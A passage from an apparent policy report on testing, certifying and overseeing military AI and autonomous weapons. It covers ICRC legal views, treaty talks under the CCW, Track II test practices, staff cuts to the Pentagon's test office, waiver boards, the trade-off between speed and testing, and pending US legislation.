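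The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. Nobody in the brigade that used the drone in January knew whether anything else could trigger it in snow. On this reading, the brigade broke the law when it launched the drone, and would have done so even if the drone had hit only tanks.

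The United States does not support a ban on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If tests showed this for a particular weapon, the duty to take precautions might even be a reason to use it instead of a crewed one. But the claim has to be tested for each weapon and each place where it would be used.

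Test evidence would matter less under the ICRC's other proposals, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest only where no civilians are present. Using the drone over farmland with tractors on it would then be unlawful, whatever its test results.

### What international texts say about testing

Several international texts call for testing, but none sets a maximum error rate or provides for inspections. In November 2023 the US government published its nonbinding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. A year later 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. They agree that military AI should have well-defined uses and that they should test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features still work.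 The declaration also mentions legal reviews as a way to comply with the law of war.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have produced similar documents. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries, not including the United States or China, endorsed a text that stresses risk assessment and robust testing.

In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that their AI projects comply with international law and NATO's values. The board hoped to finish that year, but no complete standard appears to be public. According to Callahan, NATO aims in its revised AI strategy of July 2024 to bring all AI systems under a verifiable framework for testing. The alliance's innovation programme also includes a network of test centres.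 A common standard would require places to run the tests, so the centres may be the more useful step.

The most detailed wording on testing comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The December version of the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) would have required states to test autonomous weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", and to review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted to remove "significant" and urged caution about tests based on realistic simulations. That caution is reasonable because simulators are hard to validate.

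By July 2026 the draft was stronger. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called for tests in realistic and variable operational environments, and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also prohibited use where the effects of an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires, which is close to the ICRC's own argument. An army that tested the example drone only in summer would struggle to meet the requirement for variable environments.

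The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, though it did not name them. According to the automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair's summary of what remained included a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

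The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

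The expert group instead has 2027 and 2028 to write an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. This convention will therefore probably not impose a binding duty to test before 2029, if it ever does.

A field manual by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, may help lawyers sooner. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the manual sets out realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with legal questions for each. Testers could turn those scenarios into trials to give lawyers evidence about the situations they have to judge.

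### What experts from rival countries agreed

Private experts have agreed on more detail than governments have. In December 2024, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, including academics and former officials, completed a list of 22 practices for testing and evaluating military AI after nearly two years of unofficial talks. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the list.

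Much of it resembles the American and British rules. Testers should work in conditions as close as possible to real use, test the whole system as well as its parts, and plan from the start for the evidence a legal review will need. Before an army uses a system in a new operational setting, such as the drone's first winter, it should look for new hazards and deal with them.

Other items go beyond most national rules. Test plans should identify the catastrophic errors a system could make, especially in strategic command and control, and explain how to prevent or detect them. Governments should consider adopting common standards for investigating serious incidents, publish parts of their test processes, and consider which practices could go into a binding agreement. Until they have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle, meaning caution and review when the effects of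 something new are unknown or disputed.

The list is not binding, and the experts did not speak for their governments. It also does not settle difficult quantities, such as how many trials are enough. Still, it is decent evidence that specialists from rival powers largely agree on what good testing involves, so disagreement about method is unlikely to be the main obstacle to common rules.

### Could states trust each other's certificates?

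Allies have good reason to want each other's test results. In 2003 an American missile battery shot down a British Tornado that had not responded to its identification query, killing both crew members. Test results showing how the battery treated friendly aircraft that did not respond would have been very useful to Britain.

Civil aviation authorities often accept each other's aircraft certificates because they use similar standards and can check each other's work. Disclosure also does an airline little harm, even if a competitor learns the strongest crosswind in which its aircraft may land. Disclosing the limits of a military system is riskier, because an enemy could exploit the knowledge that a drone is not approved for snow. But if a certificate keeps the operating envelope secret, other states can't tell which conditions the approval covers.

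States could publish their testing procedures and keep the results secret. This would reveal little, and outsiders could at least point out a missing step, such as the lack of independent test data. But testers who follow a careful process can still approve a bad drone.

A state could also publish only the results that concern civilians. It might announce that the drone passed 2,995 civilian vehicles without attacking any, and leave out the tanks it missed. But even this can help an enemy. If the army announced that the drone never attacks a vehicle marked with a red cross, an enemy might paint red crosses on its tanks, even though the law prohibits it.

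A neutral laboratory could instead test the drone on secret images and announce only whether it passed. The owner would have to trust the laboratory with the model, and other states would have to trust that the army fielded the version the laboratory had tested. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file, would help with the second problem. The code changes if any parameter changes, but nobody can work out the parameters from it. If the army left the fingerprint with the laboratory, inspectors could check it against the model in a drone recovered after an incident. An army that retrains its recogniser every week would need a new test and a new fingerprint each time.

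Arrangements like these could work between allies, who already share secrets and can run trials together. One ally could use another's test data in its own Article 36 review, though its lawyers would have to check that the data cover the places where its forces expect to fight.

Rivals have little reason to believe each other's safety certificates, since each would gain by exaggerating its systems' safety, which the other could not easily check. The December 2025 draft only encouraged states to exchange practices, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy, which could exempt nearly everything an outsider would need to check a certificate. Rivals are more likely to exchange findings about accidents. If a drone crosses a border by mistake and attacks, both governments may want to establish quickly that a fault was responsible, and the owner might reveal a weakness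 in the drone to avoid a war.

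## Who decides, and how speed is weighed against testing

Exaggerated safety claims are a problem within a single army too. The company that sells the example drone wants it to pass, and so do the officers who asked for it. If the drone attacks tractors, someone outside both groups has to be able to find that out and tell the person who decides whether to approve it.

### Four roles

| Role | Decision | Likely bias |
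|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the drone is ready for government tests | Towards passing it, because failure puts the contract at risk |
| Tester | What the trials showed | Towards caution, because testers get the blame for a missed fault but seldom for a delay |
| Certifier | Whether the drone meets a given set of requirements | Towards the written requirements, even if they leave out snow |
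| Commander | Whether to accept the risk of using it | Towards whatever helps in the current fight |

In the American system, senior officials rely on test results when they accept the risk of fielding a drone, as do field commanders when they accept the risk of launching it on a particular day.

Testers' bias is a good reason not to give them the final decision, and in the United States they don't normally make it. They report their findings, and the decision goes to an official who must also consider the soldiers waiting for the drone. Testers are independent if the people who want the drone fielded can't rewrite the testers' report or control their data, budget or promotions.

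Independence also makes a second round of checks more useful. Suppose the developer's checks miss one serious fault in five, and so do the government's. The two rounds together might miss only one in 25 if the government testers choose their own conditions and collect their own data. But if they work from the developer's images and reports, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the combined miss rate could stay close to one in five.

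Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to provide this kind of check. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress acted after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a bad result can reach them without going through the service that wants the weapon.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

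In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The order also removed all but one of its senior executive posts and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the office had 94 employees at the time. Some of the 126 authorised posts were therefore probably vacant.

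The department said an internal review had found duplicated work and functions that the law didn't require. It expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year and to field weapons faster. The duplication claim has some merit, because DOT&E mostly oversees trials that the services' own test agencies run. But those agencies answer to the heads of the services that want the weapons. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the cuts, and asked how it accounted for the services reducing their own test capabilities.

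GAO reported on 30 June 2026 that DOT&E had recovered to 45 posts, but unevenly. Land warfare posts fell from 19 to 4 and had reached only 5 by January 2026, while cyber posts fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9. Staff also told the auditors that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming an enemy would use against the example drone.

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E judged that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from 2.1 to 3.8.

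DOT&E's oversight is thinnest for the fast-track "middle tier" programmes. In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active ones, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase oversight of them. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires. An armed drone that picks its own targets would be a stronger candidate for the list than most fast-track projects, but the law doesn't explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such a drone.

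The reorganisation also weakened DOT&E in less visible ways. Senior deputies with roughly the standing of a two-star general used to deal with weapons programmes, and lower-ranking staff now do that job. When the contractor support ended, staff lost access to the central store of test data for about two months, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Losing access to data can leave an office with little to report, even if it is legally independent.

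GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors as saying that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The auditors did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops undetected, but a year after the cuts this is only mildly reassuring because fewer people are now checking for faults.

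### Three people for responsible AI

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has a team for responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 the team had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The military services and agencies do most of the detailed work themselves, but three people can't give much help to all of them.

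In its October 2026 report, GAO recommended that the AI office address the staff shortage. It also asked the office to define roles in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI and set how often it meets. These are basic steps, and the department had published its plan for responsible AI four years earlier.

Officials told GAO that the team was supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment and testing, and also to streamline policy barriers. The team can remove a redundant form without weakening testing, but the two aims conflict when the barrier is a test that a system might fail.

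### The board that can waive rules

The January 2026 AI strategy lets a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board can waive only non-statutory rules, so it can't set aside the operational testing that federal law requires before a major weapon goes into full production. But many of the requirements that make AI tests useful are in the department's own documents, including the AI test manual and its rule on independent test data. The Department of War strategy does not exempt these documents from waiver, set criteria for granting waivers, or require the board to publish its decisions. It is unclear whether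 the board could also waive Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure.

There is a good argument for such a board. Permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), and one service doesn't have to accept another's test results. The board could spare a harmless scheduling tool a second identical review. Courtney, a navy lieutenant, objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay.

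A more serious concern is that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees developmental testing, also runs the board. In August 2025 the department put the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is responsible for guidance on testing AI, under the same official. One under secretary is therefore responsible for speeding up AI projects, overseeing their early tests and waiving rules about those tests. DOT&E is outside that chain of command, so the cuts to it matter more.

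### The case for speed

The strategy is a set of orders and does not lay out a formal argument, but its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Delay costs lives, because soldiers fight without equipment that would have helped them.
2. Enemies will not wait. Military AI is a race, and "speed wins".
3. Use in the field teaches more than tests do, so units should get AI early and send back feedback "within days not years".
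4. Testing can follow fielding, because developers can correct faults with updates.

The conclusion is that the department should usually field a promising system before testing is complete. Some evidence supports each step of the argument, but it is stronger for some kinds of system than for others.

### Lives lost to delay

Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that fewer soldiers go without what they need.

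The best-known case of weighing speed against testing predates most military AI. In February 2005, marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles because roadside bombs were killing the crews of lighter ones. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that staff at home had let the request stall, and large-scale buying began only in 2007. Thousands of the vehicles reached Iraq within about 18 months, while testing continued during production. Officials credit them with saving many lives, although economists have disputed how many.

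The case shows that delay can kill and that fast fielding can work, but testing didn't cause the delay. The vehicles also suited fast fielding unusually well, because engineers can learn a lot about their armour by blowing up a few of them, and an armour fault doesn't make a vehicle attack anyone.

The evidence for newer technology is more general. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that operations in 2026 exposed the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology, but it does not attribute this to testing. There seems to be no public case of American soldiers dying because an AI system was waiting for tests.

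Even if delay does cost lives, the army has to compare them with the lives that a fault would cost. Suppose two soldiers die each month for lack of the example drone. There is a 30 per cent chance that the drone has a serious fault, which would kill 60 people before the army grounded it. A month of tests would catch two-thirds of such faults, and six months would catch them all. Leaving aside the time needed for repairs:

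| Choice | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths from a fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Test for one month | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Test for six months | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A short test is the best choice. If the chance of a fault were only 3 per cent, fielding the drone at once would be slightly better than testing it for a month. But the army can't know how likely a fault is without evidence about the drone, and most of that evidence comes from tests. The deaths from waiting would be among soldiers, while many of those from a faulty recogniser would be among civilians, whom "operational risk" may not count.

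### Enemies who will not wait

The war in Ukraine is good evidence that opponents adapt quickly. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that an army may not be able to catch up once a major war begins, because it would have to rewrite its doctrine and training as well as build drones. This is a strong reason to start early, including on testing.

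The need for speed is a fairly weak reason to cut testing. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's use of AI, including slow bureaucracy, a weak industrial base and dependence on Chinese parts. An army that abolished testing could therefore still be short of drones. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight, and warns that gutting them could discourage units from using AI.

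Two former directors of DOT&E, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), make the same point more forcefully in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They argue that cutting tests can slow adoption even when it speeds delivery, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits nobody has established.

They give no figures for how often this happens, and they are defending an office they used to run. Test pilots did shut down DARPA's dogfighting program even though its software had done very well in simulation, which gives the argument some support. But soldiers who are losing a battle may well use whatever arrives, tested or not. The argument probably applies best to peacetime and limited wars, when commanders can be choosy.

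### Learning in the field

Soldiers use equipment in ways that testers don't anticipate, and a real enemy is more inventive than people hired to play one in a test. Since 2021, the navy's Task Force 59 has operated commercial uncrewed boats with AI that looks for unusual activity. Courtney credits it with greatly shortening the time between a need at sea and a technical solution. That is a good result for boats that watch and report, because a false alarm only wastes a patrol and the crew soon discovers the mistake.

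An armed system gives much poorer feedback. AI significantly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran in 2026, according to Steckler. Strikes are easy to count, but it is much harder to establish whether each one hit the right target, as the attack on the school in Minab showed. A department that measures deployment speed and use, as the strategy requires, will learn about those much sooner than about wrongful attacks.

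Schmidt and Guertin accept that front-line units should become test beds, provided that the trials are controlled and reversible. The planning assistant meets the reversibility condition more easily than the drone, because an officer can discard a badly drawn search area before anyone launches into it, while nobody can reverse an attack on a tractor. The army could still learn from the drone in the field by keeping it at the supervised stage of a graduated licence.

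### Testing after fielding

The M16 rifle is the classic example of the danger of delaying tests. After the US army adopted it, the army switched to a different gunpowder and sent many rifles to Vietnam without cleaning kits, and rifles jammed in combat. A congressional inquiry in 1967 mainly blamed the new powder, which the army had not tested enough before introducing it. The army corrected the faults, but soldiers in combat had in effect done much of the testing.

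By contrast, the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York gun in 1985 after poor results in trials. It had spent about $1.8 billion, but soldiers never had to rely on the gun in a war.

Software is easier to correct than a rifle, which makes later testing more reasonable than it was in the 1960s. An update can reach every drone in days if the developer knows what to fix. But once the army has bought 5,000 drones and trained its brigades around them, it will find it much harder to act on a bad test result. Schmidt and Guertin also warn that an impressive demonstration can create false confidence by hiding a weakness that only an independent trial would reveal.

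Testing after fielding also needs staff, and the department is relying on it more while it has fewer people to check that the tests take place. The army's XM7 rifle is a current case to watch. Defense-Aerospace reports that units have begun to receive limited numbers under rapid-fielding rules while wider adoption is under review, but this isn't evidence that the rifle is faulty.

The argument for speed is reasonable for office tools and for many systems that only observe, where mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. It is weakest for a weapon that picks its own targets, but the strategy puts nearly the same pressure on both to move fast.

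### Matching the tests to the risk

Courtney proposes to separate them with three tiers of certification, run by a joint board:

| Tier | Examples | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, office automation | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis aids, logistics, predictive maintenance | A 15-day review that builds on another service's certificate |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | A full assurance case under the AI test manual |

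A file listing the model's training data, components and known weaknesses would go with the model when it moved between services. If the board missed its deadlines during its first 18 months, certification would return to the services. This would remove most of the pressure to waive tests for weapons, because easy cases would no longer wait in the same queue as weapons.

Deciding which tier a system belongs in is difficult. The brigade's planning assistant summarises patrol reports, which sounds like tier 1, and analyses intelligence, which is tier 2. But it also draws the drone's area, which determines how many civilian vehicles the drone will pass. A programme office in a hurry would describe the assistant as a summarising tool, so someone outside that office should choose the tier, based on what happens if the output is wrong.

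Tier 3 also has a gap, because the manual it relies on excludes generative AI. A language model that recommends targets would be assigned to this tier, the strictest, which has no agreed test for it. Courtney proposes that the head of the AI office chair the board, although that official also has to report on how fast AI projects are moving.

The plan is one officer's proposal, dated April 2026 and published through the Naval Postgraduate School. The Pentagon does not seem to have adopted the plan, which has no cost estimate. Courtney expects the services to resist giving up their own certification.

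### Writing the tests into law

The board can't waive a statute, so the surest way to protect a testing requirement is to put it into law. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would do this for "high-consequence" uses of AI. Before a system for such a use went into operation, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it had gone through realistic tests, legal review and several other steps.

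The bill covers software that recommends targets for lethal attacks, and Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out such software. The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons. The example drone would be illegal, but the version that attacks only the vehicle an operator taps could go ahead if the defence secretary certified it. The bill has no general exception for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, which is the loosest exemption in the 2023 directive.

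Gillibrand's bill has weaknesses as a testing law. It sets no pass mark, and its requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application". The department would have to notify Congress 15 days before it first used a category of high-consequence AI, but it could use later systems in that category without notice. Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

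The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. According to Courtney, its main provision on testing required the defence secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models. The team must produce a framework with performance standards and test procedures by June 2027. This framework could eventually give the services the common standards they lack, but the strategy's leading projects had to hold their first demonstrations by July 2026, almost a year before the framework is due.

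The same act requires the department to request "sufficient" money for DOT&E to do its job but sets no figure, which leaves room for disagreement about how much is enough. The Pentagon's next budget request nevertheless proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would have done more than write the existing reviews of autonomous weapons into law. It would have made DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", required weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and created a database of failures and near misses. The database might be the most useful of the three, because all the other brigades could learn from one brigade's near miss with a tractor.

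Negotiators from the two chambers have since agreed on a joint text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. Congress must still pass it, and the president must sign it. It is unclear whether the text keeps the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons.

Some provisions that help testers survived. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Warren's letter had complained about both, since the reports had disappeared from the office's website by the end of July. Another section bars trainee pilots from flying the T-7 training jet until testing and corrective work are done.

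The bill also provides for a "test and evaluation repository". GAO had asked whether DOT&E needs its own store of test data, so that it can't lose access again when a contract ends. But the House Armed Services Committee described its version as a list of places where the military could run tests. If the final text follows that version, testers will be able to book a range more easily, but DOT&E will still depend on a contractor for the results.
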